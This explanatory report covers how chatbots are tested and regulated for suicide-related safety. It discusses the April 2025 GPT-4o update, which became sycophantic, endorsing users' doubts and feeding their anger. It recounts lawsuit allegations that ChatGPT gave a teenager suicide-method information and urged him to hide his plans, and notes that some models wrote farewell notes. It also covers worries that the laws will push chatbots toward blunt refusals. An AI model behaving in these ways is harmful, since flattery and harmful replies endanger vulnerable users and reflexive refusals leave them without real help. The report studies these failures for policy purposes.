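Here m is the number of conversations per scenario and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 1,000 conversations from 100 scenarios and ρ at 0.5, the effective number is 1,000 ÷ 5.5, or about 182. The limit on the failure rate then rises to 1.65%, and the figure of 3,600 people rises to 19,800.

The value of 0.5 is an illustration. Nobody can estimate the real value from a test with no failures, because estimating it requires failures to compare. But failures do cluster, as GPT-5.1's did on one of McBain's most dangerous questions.

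The test cases don't represent real users either, so results can overstate or understate the risk. Companies choose hard cases, so ordinary users probably fare better than the scores suggest. OpenAI described its tests for GPT-5.1 as close to a "worst case", typically very long conversations into which it had put bad replies from earlier models. But test authors can include only the dangers they have thought of, and few would have thought of the private code of shapes and colours that one of Ash's users invented. Real users can also keep trying after a refusal. Neither 3,600 nor 19,800 is therefore a forecast, but either is reason enough not to treat a clean test as proof of safety.

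### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-documented release mistake was an update to GPT-4o that had done well in tests. The company finished rolling it out on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. In an account published on 2 May, it said the update had made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, the model endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

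The update combined several changes that had each looked helpful. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. People tend to like being agreed with, and OpenAI thought the new reward had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It also had evidence that ChatGPT's memory could make the flattery worse in some cases.

Before launch, OpenAI's standard automated tests generally looked good, and a small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. No test in the release process measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, so OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of a few people's impressions, despite the good results. It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

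By Sunday 27 April, users' reactions showed that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when the metrics look good.

The user trial was the least reliable evidence because it asked people whether they liked the product, and the fault was one that people tend to like. More participants would have made the result more precise but no more useful. A person in despair may also prefer a chatbot that agrees with them, so approval ratings are a bad test of self-harm safeguards in general. The expert testers had noticed the problem, but no rule set how much their opinion counted in the decision.

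According to Lawdragon (2026), a legal magazine, OpenAI withdrew the update a week after the rollout and less than three weeks after Adam Raine's death. He died before the update came out, so it can't have contributed. His parents' complaint quotes OpenAI's admission about overly supportive replies, which concerned this later version, but they claim that OpenAI cut short its testing of the original GPT-4o in May 2024.

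### Watching after release

Tests can't cover everything, so a developer has to keep checking real conversations after release. OpenAI began publishing early results from such checks with GPT-5.1. It distinguishes these online measurements, which estimate how common a problem is among actual users, from the difficult tests it runs before release. The two can disagree without either being wrong, because a model may do worse on a worst-case test while bad replies become rarer in ordinary use, or because ordinary use may change in a way that no test anticipated.

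*Sampling* is difficult because few users are at risk and some failures are rare. If a failure affects 1% of people at risk, reviewers need about 300 conversations with such people to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If 0.15% of users are at risk, a random sample would need about 200,000 users to include that many. A developer will therefore mostly sample conversations that a classifier has flagged. But that sample excludes everyone the classifier missed, so the developer also needs a smaller random sample of unflagged conversations, as Slingshot AI took for its audit of Ash.

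After release, Google combines automated systems with human review, and draws on usage logs, user feedback, social media and trusted partners. Outside reports are useful because they don't depend on the company's detector, but they arrive late, and feedback can't come from users who have died.

*Incident review* starts when a serious case comes to light. Investigators need the whole conversation, the exact model and system prompt, the contents of the chatbot's memory, every flag, and a record of who saw the flags. The company has to save these at the time, because it may later change the prompt. Each incident should then become a new test that later versions must pass.

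*Rollback* means returning to the previous version. It works only if the company has kept that version ready to run and has decided beforehand what would trigger the switch. In April 2025 OpenAI could change the prompt within hours, but the full rollback took about a day. That is quick, but if 1.2 million people at risk use ChatGPT each week, about 170,000 of them would use it on an average day, even if each used it only once that week.

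*Outside auditors* can check what a company says about itself if the company gives them access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to compare their apps with their APIs for the evaluation it published on 31 August 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic also shared anonymised information about how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health, which helped Transluce make its simulated users more realistic. None of the other tests with simulated users had this information. Transluce ran more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 variants of models from at least eight developers. More than 30 clinical experts helped define what to look for.

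The results were mostly encouraging. Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they did much more than earlier ones to connect people with human help. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The remaining failures occurred mainly when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Some models still helped with creative writing when the details suggested it was about the user's own suicide, and a few helped write farewell notes.

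Transluce published its transcripts and a template of its agreements with the three companies, so readers can judge how independent it was. Its access still depended on the companies' consent, and one with something to hide could decline. GPT-4o and the other older models are also no longer in the consumer apps, so Transluce could test them only through the API. Nobody outside the companies can now examine the product people were using in early 2025, with its prompt, memory and filters. Companies should keep a working copy of every version they release, for auditors as well as courts.

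### Whether better replies change what users do

All the scores above rate chatbot replies, and none measures whether a person called anyone, felt safer the next morning or was alive a year later. Hardly anyone has tested whether better chatbot replies lead to better outcomes, though the assumption is reasonable because the replies clinicians ask for resemble what trained people do in a crisis.

There is some evidence that chatbots can help. Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika and reported in 2024 that 30 of them had volunteered that it stopped them from attempting suicide. These accounts matter, but the survey had no comparison group and could reach only people who had survived and were still using the app. Heinz and colleagues ran a randomised trial of the chatbot Therabot with 210 adults and reported in 2025 that symptoms of depression and anxiety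 had fallen further among its users than among people on a waiting list. This is much better evidence, but it applies to a chatbot built for therapy and supervised by staff, and the trial was far too small to show any effect on suicide.

The evidence of harm has similar gaps. The lawsuits describe individual deaths in detail but can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. In 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI published a four-week experiment with 981 people, in which those who used ChatGPT most each day ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. The researchers had randomly assigned the type of conversation, but participants chose how long to spend, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Vowels and colleagues cite other research in which the link between intensive use and wellbeing depended on people's offline social networks, so a reply that helps someone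 with friends may hold back someone without them.

A company could learn a lot by randomly giving users one of two reputable versions of a safeguard, such as a crisis banner that lists a friend first and one that lists a helpline first. It could count how many people press the call button and, with a crisis line's cooperation and the users' consent, how many get through. The results would still need careful interpretation, because a user who stops typing may have called someone or may have given up.

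Deaths are harder to study, although ChatGPT has enough users for a trial. If a safeguard reduced the share of high-risk people who die within a couple of years from 3%, the lower end of Litman's estimate, to 2.4%, a trial would need about 11,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. ChatGPT's at-risk users probably die at a much lower rate than the patients Litman had in mind. If their rate were a tenth as high and the safeguard reduced it by the same proportion, each group would need about 117,000 people, which is still a small fraction of the users OpenAI estimates are at risk in a single week. The difficulties are getting consent, protecting privacy and finding out afterwards who has died. It would also be wrong to give one group a safeguard that the researchers believed was worse, so a trial could compare two versions only if experts were unsure which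 was better.

### A checklist for judging a release file

A release file is the record a company keeps of why it launched a product. An auditor or regulator who gets to read one could go through it like this:

| Look for | Be suspicious of |
|---|---|
| Pass marks with a date earlier than the test results | A single average, or a pass mark that appears only after the scores |
| The exact model, system prompt and memory settings that went to users | Tests of the bare model only, or of a prompt that changed afterwards |
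| The number of separate scenarios, the conversations from each, and the margin of error | A percentage alone |
| Scores for the previous version and one fixed older model on the same test | Improvements with no starting rate |
| Conversations as long as those of the heaviest users, including some spread over weeks | Tests that stop after 20 messages |
| A separate count of the worst failures, with the transcripts | Dangerous replies averaged in with kind ones |
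| Results for harmless messages and for empty replies | A scoring system in which every refusal is safe |
| Who wrote the cases, who scored them, and how far outside clinicians agreed | A test that the company designed alongside the fix it measures |
| Written misgivings from testers, with an answer to each | User approval ratings as evidence of safety |
| The name of the person who could have delayed the launch, and their reasons for not doing so | Approval by a committee without minutes |
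| A monitoring plan that samples unflagged conversations and states what would trigger a rollback | A promise to keep monitoring |
| Past incidents, and the new test that each one led to | No incidents at all in a product with millions of users |

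## Meeting the statutory duties

Until new California rules take effect in July 2027, American law lets companies decide almost everything that goes into a release file. Twelve states have passed laws on companion chatbots, and all of them require a protocol, a set procedure for detecting users who express suicidal thoughts and referring them to help. A law can also require that the company publish the protocol or test it before release, or that someone measure its performance. Only measurement and testing can show whether the protocol works, and few of the laws require much of either.

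### California's SB 243

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, covers any AI system that gives human-like replies and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. This definition depends on what the product can do, not how the company markets it, so the law probably covers ChatGPT and Gemini as well as Character.AI. It exempts some voice assistants, bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help, and video game characters that can't discuss mental health or self-harm.

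The duties fall on the operator, the company that offers the chatbot to people in California. If a start-up builds a companion app on another company's model, the start-up has to provide the safeguards.

An operator may not let its chatbot talk to users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include a referral to a crisis service for users who express suicidal thoughts, and the operator must publish the details on its website. The law sets no standard for how well the protocol has to work.

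If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them they are talking to an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual content. Because these duties depend on that knowledge, the operator has little reason to check whether a user is a minor.

From July 2027, operators must report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The report covers their protocols and the number of crisis referrals the chatbot issued, and the office will publish the data. Operators must also use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", a phrase the law does not define.

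The number of referrals is a poor measure of safety, because it includes every false alarm and leaves out the people at risk whom the system missed. An earlier version of the bill, summarised in a legislative analysis (California Legislature's *SB 243*), required independent audits and a count of how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. Dropping the audits was a loss, but the count would have done some harm, because it would have made a chatbot look worse for asking people directly whether they were thinking of killing themselves.

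Anyone injured by a violation can sue for a court order, legal fees and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. A family might also cite the violation as evidence of negligence. But a company that had a protocol may not have violated this law, even if the protocol failed.

### Adam's Law

California went much further with a second law, SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. Officially named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, it protects users under 18, and most of it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires an operator to complete a written risk assessment before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot that minors can use.

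The assessment must summarise the results of "any evaluation" of each kind of harm the law covers, cite the public benchmarks the operator consulted, and describe its other tests. An operator that relied only on public benchmarks, such as VERA-MH, must explain why it ran no other tests. All operators must also take and document reasonable steps to reduce the risks they found. These duties assume that the operator has run tests, but the law sets no minimum number of tests and no pass mark, so an operator could report a bad result, describe its response, and launch.

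An update counts as a substantial modification if it "materially changes" how the chatbot functions or performs. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 would almost certainly have qualified. Editing a system prompt might also qualify, because Fable 5.1's score on long conversations depended heavily on having a system prompt.

Several rules address how safeguards fail in long use. By default, a minor can chat for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change this. The daily limit is well below the use the Raines allege. Memory of earlier chats is also off by default, although an operator may leave it on for users aged 16 and 17 if the operator has effective controls to keep its safety measures from degrading.

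*California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but the law does not always require this. An operator that finds a credible and imminent threat must either notify a parent whose account is linked or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. If the operator learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must tell a parent where practicable and keep the relevant chats for at least three years.

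Independent auditors must check compliance, starting by January 2029 for products already on the market and then every two years. They can see the risk assessment and the evidence behind it, so they will be the first outsiders with a legal right to read something like a release file. The public will get only a high-level summary. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, probably including most makers of companion apps, are exempt from the audits until 2032.

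A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for them, can sue over a failure to provide the crisis protocol, the default limits or the other protections in the product. They can't sue under the law over a missing or careless risk assessment. Only public prosecutors can enforce that duty, with penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for negligence and $15,000 for an intentional violation. Families keep any claims they have under other laws.

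Adam's Law also repeals SB 243's special rules for known minors. California laws normally take effect on 1 January and most replacement rules start on 1 July, so the three-hour reminders appear to lapse for the first half of 2027. The basic suicide protocol stays in force throughout.

Business groups led by CalChamber (2026) opposed an early draft unless the legislature amended it. A later draft, summarized by CalMatters (2026), imposed a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk to minors, and allowed punitive damages. The enacted version mentions neither. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) describes OpenAI's part in the negotiations. OpenAI supported the result.

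### New York's two laws

New York's first companion law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to DeFiore's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) defines an AI companion more narrowly than California does. The definition covers only systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. The law exempts products that companies design and market mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. It clearly covers Replika, but OpenAI could argue that it does not cover ChatGPT.

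The companion must have a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect suicidal ideation and self-harm and for referring the user to a crisis service. Self-harm includes injury without intent to die. The operator must also remind users of every age that they aren't talking to a human. The law doesn't require the operator to publish, measure or test the protocol. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties under the law. Penalties are up to $15,000 a day and go to a suicide prevention fund.

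The second law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), covers nearly any generative chatbot that holds an ongoing conversation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bans twelve kinds of "unsafe" features for minors, including replies that promote or facilitate suicide or self-harm, rather than requiring another protocol. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. The law doesn't mention testing, but the risk of a penalty for what a chatbot writes gives companies a strong reason to test it.

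One ban could make minors less safe. It forbids a chatbot to use information about a minor's mental health that it learned more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session. Read literally, this would stop OpenAI from using its safety summaries in a minor's later chats. It might also cover the weeks of history that OpenAI's parent alerts seem to rely on. Hochul appears to intend a broad reading. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, quotes her as saying that chatbots will no longer be allowed to keep sensitive information about a minor's health. California's memory rule avoids this problem by exempting information needed for a child's safety.

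The bans apply to every user until the operator has verified by an approved method that they are an adult. A 40-year-old New Yorker who refuses an age check could therefore get a chatbot that is not allowed to recall that he was suicidal the day before.

### The other states

Legislators in 37 states introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, compare the laws that had passed by September. Hawaii's is already in force, and nine other states' laws take effect in 2027. The four principles that Tobey and colleagues find across the laws do not include testing before release.

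| Law | Must a protocol exist? | Must the company publish it? | Must anyone measure how it performs? | Must the company test before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Yes | Yes | A yearly count of referrals, from July 2027 | No |
| California, Adam's Law (minors, from July 2027) | Yes | A high-level description | Audits by 2029, for larger companies | In effect yes, but with no pass mark |
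| New York, 2025 law | Yes | No | No | No |
| New York, 2026 law (minors, from January 2027) | No, it bans harmful replies instead | No | No | No |
| Washington (from January 2027) | Yes | Yes | A published yearly count of referrals | No |
| Oregon (from January 2027) | Yes | Yes | A yearly report on referrals, in the bill as of March 2026 | No |
| Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Rhode Island | Yes | In some states | Hawaii requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation | Not among the common provisions |

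Oregon and Washington require operators to have the protocol in place and publish it before offering the product, as Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) explains. A company can meet this requirement without testing the chatbot. Washington also requires reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging self-harm or describing how to do it, according to LexBlog. Users can sue in both states.

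Oregon's law comes closest to dealing with people for whom referrals don't work. If someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after the chatbot has given them crisis resources, the operator must provide "additional intervention" based on clinical best practice. The versions of OpenAI's Model Spec in force in 2025 did not include this step. Colorado and Georgia also require a way to escalate repeated or severe cases.

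Connecticut's law forbids offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. California's legislature passed a similar ban, *AB 1064*, in 2025, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Such a rule is hard to meet because nearly any chatbot can give a harmful reply if enough people talk to it for long enough. A company would need extensive tests to argue that a failure wasn't foreseeable, and those tests would probably reveal some failures.

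### Federal action

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law nationally, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they test these chatbots for harm to children before and after release. The commission was using its power to study an industry and did not accuse any company of breaking the law. It can publish its findings or open a case, but it doesn't have to do either, and the outcome of this inquiry is unclear.

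Congress has considered several bills, including the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors and require age checks. A year later, the Associated Press still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI (ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026).

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a federal law to override many of them. The order can't repeal state laws by itself. By early April 2026 the task force had sued no state and Congress had passed no override, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Regulation Tracker* (2026). The order exempted child safety laws from the proposed override, so the parts of state chatbot laws that protect minors may be safer than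 the parts that protect everyone.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

No EU rule specifically requires a chatbot to have a suicide protocol. The AI Act bans systems that manipulate people or exploit their age or disability in ways likely to cause significant harm, which could cover an extreme case. The Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents, including deaths that a model directly or indirectly led to. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to assess risks to users' mental health, including before they launch features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. This duty covers a chatbot built into such a service, but it is less certain whether it covers a stand-alone chatbot.

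The EU's new product liability directive applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and counts medically recognised psychological harm as damage. This gives developers another reason to keep records of their tests, though the directive doesn't require any particular test.

Britain's Online Safety Act requires services within its scope to assess the risk of illegal content, including content that encourages suicide, and to repeat the assessment before any significant change to the service. They must also prevent children from encountering material that promotes suicide or self-injury or gives instructions for either.

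Parliament wrote the Act mainly with social media and search engines in mind. Ofcom, the regulator, explained in November 2024 that the Act covers chatbots that search the web and those that users create and share with one another. A chatbot that only talks privately with one user can fall outside it, although most of the harm alleged in the American cases occurred in such conversations. In February 2026 the government promised to extend the rules on illegal content to all chatbots.

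### The state attorneys general

States can also use their existing consumer protection laws. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against the company, which share lawyers and long identical passages. Two months earlier, Meta had agreed to settle with states over children's safety on its social media platforms. The settlement was for $18 billion, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026).

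According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that ChatGPT was safe. They allege that the chatbot assisted with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. They also allege that OpenAI rushed releases with too little safety testing. The statements they consider misleading include the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+ and a pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. A secondary charge is that the company collected children's data without proper consent.

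A deception claim can be easier to prove than a claim that a chatbot caused a death. In general, a state has to show that a company's statement was likely to mislead consumers about something important, but not why a particular person died. Anything a company publishes about its tests could therefore create liability, even if every number is correct. For example, OpenAI could have advertised either of two improvements for its October 2025 update, and a parent who read only the larger one might have misjudged how safe the product was.

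Companies may publish less about their tests to avoid being sued for describing them wrongly, and researchers would then lose the most detailed evidence they have. Laws that require publication help prevent this. They also give prosecutors specific promises to check, since a company that publishes a protocol and doesn't follow it has misled its users.

*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack. OpenAI points to parental controls, break reminders and ChatGPT for Teens, acknowledges that no system can be perfect, and wants policies that apply to the whole industry instead of one company. The last point is reasonable, because most of the state laws apply to everyone and a lawsuit doesn't. But "industry-leading" is a claim about safety. Courts usually tolerate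 vague boasting in advertisements, and OpenAI may argue that some of the statements in these suits were just boasting. That argument is much weaker for statements about what the company tested or what a feature does.

### Objections to the laws

Critics say the laws are too vague to follow. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection and AI, told the Associated Press that several of New York's categories are broadly worded or undefined. She asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The law bans flattery, for example, but doesn't define it. New York's attorney general can write more detailed rules, but companies must comply from January whether or not those rules exist.

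Reason Foundation's *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* makes a similar criticism but accepts that a duty to maintain a suicide protocol is fairly concrete. It recommends objective, testable requirements, and a defence for companies that can prove they followed their protocol in good faith. Testable requirements would be an improvement, but the defence would need to require evidence that the protocol worked in tests. Otherwise, it would protect companies that had followed a bad protocol.

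The free speech objection is that a government shouldn't dictate what a chatbot may say about a lawful subject, or make adults identify themselves before discussing it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made a related argument against California's new social media law, saying it would cut young people off from "essential information and experiences". A 15-year-old who can't talk to her parents could lose similar access if companies exclude minors from chatbots altogether.

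Supporters can reply that most of the duties concern warnings, referrals and product design, and that encouraging a particular child to kill herself is very different from discussing suicide. The laws also try to limit the burden of age checks. New York requires at least one method that either needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. California lets a company skip age checks if it gives all users the protections meant for children. The objection is strongest against New York's ban on a chatbot's "personal opinions" and weakest against a duty to display a helpline number.

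The laws' wording gives most support to the worry that they will push companies towards blunt refusals. SB 243 calls for a protocol to prevent "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content", and operators must report how they "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation". A cautious lawyer could conclude that the chatbot should display a crisis line number and drop the subject. New York's second law also bans unprompted questions about a minor's emotions that go beyond a direct response. A chatbot could probably still ask a minor who says she wants to die whether she has a plan, but it is less clear that it could ask one who has stopped mentioning his friends how he is doing.

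None of these laws requires the chatbot to end the conversation, and a referral can be part of a supportive reply. Adam's Law lets a chatbot give children information about abuse, bullying and other dangers, and Oregon requires a further response when a referral hasn't worked. But the only number operators must report to California's suicide prevention office is how many referrals they made, which would be very high for a company that answered every sad message with only the 988 number.

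## Whether failing to test can be negligence

None of the state companion chatbot laws was in force when Adam Raine and Alice Carrier died in 2025, so their families depend on older law, including negligence. To win a negligence claim, a plaintiff has to prove that each of four elements is more likely than not: the defendant owed a duty of care, the defendant breached it by being less careful than a reasonable company would have been, the breach caused harm, and the harm is of a kind the law compensates.

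### Adam Raine and the week of testing

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who lived in Rancho Santa Margarita, California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was soon telling it about suicidal thoughts. His parents allege that it first encouraged him to think positively, then in January 2025 began giving him information on methods. That March he told it about attempts he had survived. He also wrote that he wanted his family to discover his plans and stop him, and ChatGPT allegedly urged him to keep the evidence hidden. He died on 11 April 2025.

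His parents blame his death partly on a rushed launch. Tech Justice Law's *Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation*, the complaint over Alice Carrier's death, makes the same claim. It alleges that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, after rigorous testing. When Sam Altman learned that Google would present a new Gemini model on 14 May, he allegedly moved the launch to 13 May and overruled safety staff who wanted more time. The complaint says testing took one week, compared with more than six months for GPT-4.

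The claim has some basis in news reporting. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressured to rush their tests, and quoted an employee who said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. A member of the testing team told the paper that the schedule was squeezed but a week was enough to complete the tests. OpenAI said it had not cut corners.

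But the hurried tests in the Post's account were for catastrophic harm, and neither the Post nor the complaint identifies a suicide test that OpenAI planned and then dropped. OpenAI's report on GPT-4o describes outside red teaming that began in early March 2024, so testing was not limited to that week. The complaint also quotes a tester who called the shortened schedule "reckless" and a "recipe for disaster", but those quotations come from an April 2025 Financial Times article about a later model, o3.

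Two senior safety researchers, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned within days of the launch. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Their team studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, so this is weak evidence about how OpenAI tested replies to suicidal users.

In its November 2025 answer to the Raines, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death. It cited its 100 referrals and his earlier suicidal thoughts. It also argued that he had obtained detailed information about suicide elsewhere, including from another AI service, and that, by his own account, people he trusted had ignored his cries for help. OpenAI accused him of misusing ChatGPT, saying that he had got round its warnings with harmless-sounding explanations and that its terms forbid using it for suicide or self-harm.

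### Whether the company owed its users a duty

Under California law, everyone must by default take reasonable care not to injure others, but courts can make an exception for a whole category of cases. Since *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), in which a cracked tap handle injured a guest, they have weighed seven factors to decide whether to make one.

Justice Groban (2026), in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*, applied these factors for a majority of the California Supreme Court. Patients had sued the drug company Gilead because it delayed developing an HIV drug that they believed was safer than the one it was selling. They conceded that the drug they took was not defective. The court ruled for Gilead, but a chatbot company would probably have a harder time with the same factors:

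| Factor | Gilead's delayed drug | A chatbot that answers suicidal users |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeability of harm | Against a duty, because nobody could know the new drug was safer before large trials | For a duty, because suicidal people were known to use chatbots |
| Certainty of the injury | No reason for an exception, because the injuries were physical | The same |
| Closeness of conduct and harm | Against a duty, because the result depended on later trials, regulators and doctors | Disputed, because the reply reaches the user directly but the user's own act follows |
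| Moral blame | Against a duty, because companies delay drugs for many decent reasons | Stronger if companies know of a hidden danger and profit from it |
| Preventing future harm | Against a duty, because it might discourage early research | Mixed, because a duty could encourage both better tests and blunt refusals |
| Burden of taking care | Against a duty, because late-stage trials take years and cost a median of $19 million | For a duty as far as the tests go, though repairs and delay cost more |

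The seventh factor is the cost and availability of insurance. Foreseeability usually matters most, and the evidence for it here is strong. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4 listed encouragement of self-harm as a danger in March 2023, the same month a Belgian man died after weeks of conversation with a chatbot. In August 2024, the month before Adam Raine started using ChatGPT, OpenAI reported that some people testing GPT-4o had used language suggesting an emotional bond with it.

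The complaints allege both that ChatGPT's replies made things worse and that OpenAI failed to call for help. California courts treat these claims differently, because the general duty of care applies to someone who creates a risk, while people usually have no duty to rescue others. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no duty to refer him to a psychiatrist. A family therefore has a stronger argument that OpenAI should have tested for harmful replies than that it should have built and tested a system for alerting parents.

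The rule differs in other states. In *Nguyen v. MIT* (2018), the highest court of Massachusetts held that a university must take reasonable steps to protect a student if it actually knows of the student's stated plans for suicide or a recent attempt. MIT won because it lacked that knowledge. By analogy, a family could argue that OpenAI had this knowledge if its staff had read the chats. It is less clear that a classifier's score would count as knowledge.

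Whether ChatGPT is legally a product also affects the duty. Groban seriously doubted that a manufacturer can be negligent over a product without a defect, but that limit may not apply if a court treats a chatbot as a service. According to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, which argues for treating social media features as products, the judge in *K.G.M. v. Meta* dismissed the product claims because she considered social media a service. The jury still found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026. If OpenAI defeated a product claim, which needs no proof of carelessness, by arguing that ChatGPT is a service, it could make the negligence claim easier to prove. However, a Californian judge in a case against Snapchat rejected the choice between product and service as a "false dichotomy".

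### The standing of "failure to test"

Most American courts don't accept failure to test as a separate claim, even where the manufacturer has a duty of care. The leading California decision concerned Mildred Valentine, who received silicone breast implants in 1975 and was diagnosed with lupus around 1976. Experts testified that her symptoms had begun before she received the implants. At the second trial, nine of twelve jurors found that the manufacturer had been negligent in testing or inspecting the implants, but the jury couldn't agree on whether this had injured her. The judge then ruled for the company.

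In *Valentine v. Baxter Healthcare Corp* (1999), Justice Reardon upheld the ruling. Juries had already cleared the company over the implants' design, manufacture and warnings, so there was no fault for a test to reveal. He also rejected an argument that long-term tests would have uncovered dangers unknown to science, because the tests were never run and nobody could say what they would have found.

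Bexis, a blogger on the defence side of drug and medical device cases, lists more than 130 rulings against a separate duty to test. The list deliberately leaves out decisions that went the other way, but it includes rulings from the highest courts of several states. Many of these courts still let jurors hear about poor testing. In *Vassallo v. Baxter* (1998), for example, the highest court of Massachusetts held that inadequate testing is relevant to whether a product was defectively designed or lacked a proper warning. In *Green v. General Motors* (1998), a New Jersey appeals court accepted inadequate testing as an explanation of how a design came to be defective.

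Some cases support the opposite view. In *Hoffman v. Sterling Drug* (1973), a federal appeals court applying Pennsylvania law let a jury decide whether a drug company had tested adequately for side effects, though Pennsylvania's own courts later refused to recognise the claim. In *Lartigue v. R J Reynolds Tobacco Company*, a federal case under Louisiana law, the judge told jurors that a manufacturer must take reasonable care in testing its finished product. ELR's *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Prods. Corp* (1973) summarises a ruling against asbestos manufacturers that had neither tested their products nor used the research already available.

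These decisions conflict less than they seem, because courts are much more willing to blame a manufacturer for poor testing when the product is defective. According to *Avoiding product liability claims*, an article on how much testing is enough, most courts had found manufacturers liable when the court could identify an omitted test that would have exposed the defect.

The Restatements, influential summaries of American law by the American Law Institute, take a similar position. The Second Restatement of Torts includes reasonable inspections and tests in a manufacturer's duty of care. The Third, on product liability, recognises only defects in manufacture, design and warnings. But under its comments, a seller "is charged with knowledge of what reasonable testing would reveal", so a company that didn't do such testing can't defend itself by saying it didn't know what the tests would have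 shown.

Unless a court treats ChatGPT as a service, proving that OpenAI tested too little would not be enough for the Raines. They would also have to prove that GPT-4o was defective or lacked a proper warning. If they prove that, the rushed launch helps to explain how the product reached their son with that fault.

### What reasonable care required

Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known account of breach in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), after a barge broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. In his formula, failing to take a precaution is negligent if

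B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. For a test, P has to be the reduction in the probability of harm that the test would bring about, because even a well-tested chatbot sometimes fails.

California's standard jury instruction on negligent design is very close to the equation, although judges don't normally give jurors the equation itself. Under the instruction, jurors must weigh the likelihood and severity of the harm the company should have known about against the burden of reducing that harm.

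Suppose a programme of long test conversations, clinical review and repairs had cost OpenAI $5 million. American transport regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million. At that value, the programme would have been worth its cost if it had at least a 38% chance of preventing a single death (5 ÷ 13). ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in late 2023. At the rate OpenAI estimated two years later, about 150,000 of them would have shown signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. OpenAI didn't have that estimate in 2024, but it could have made one.

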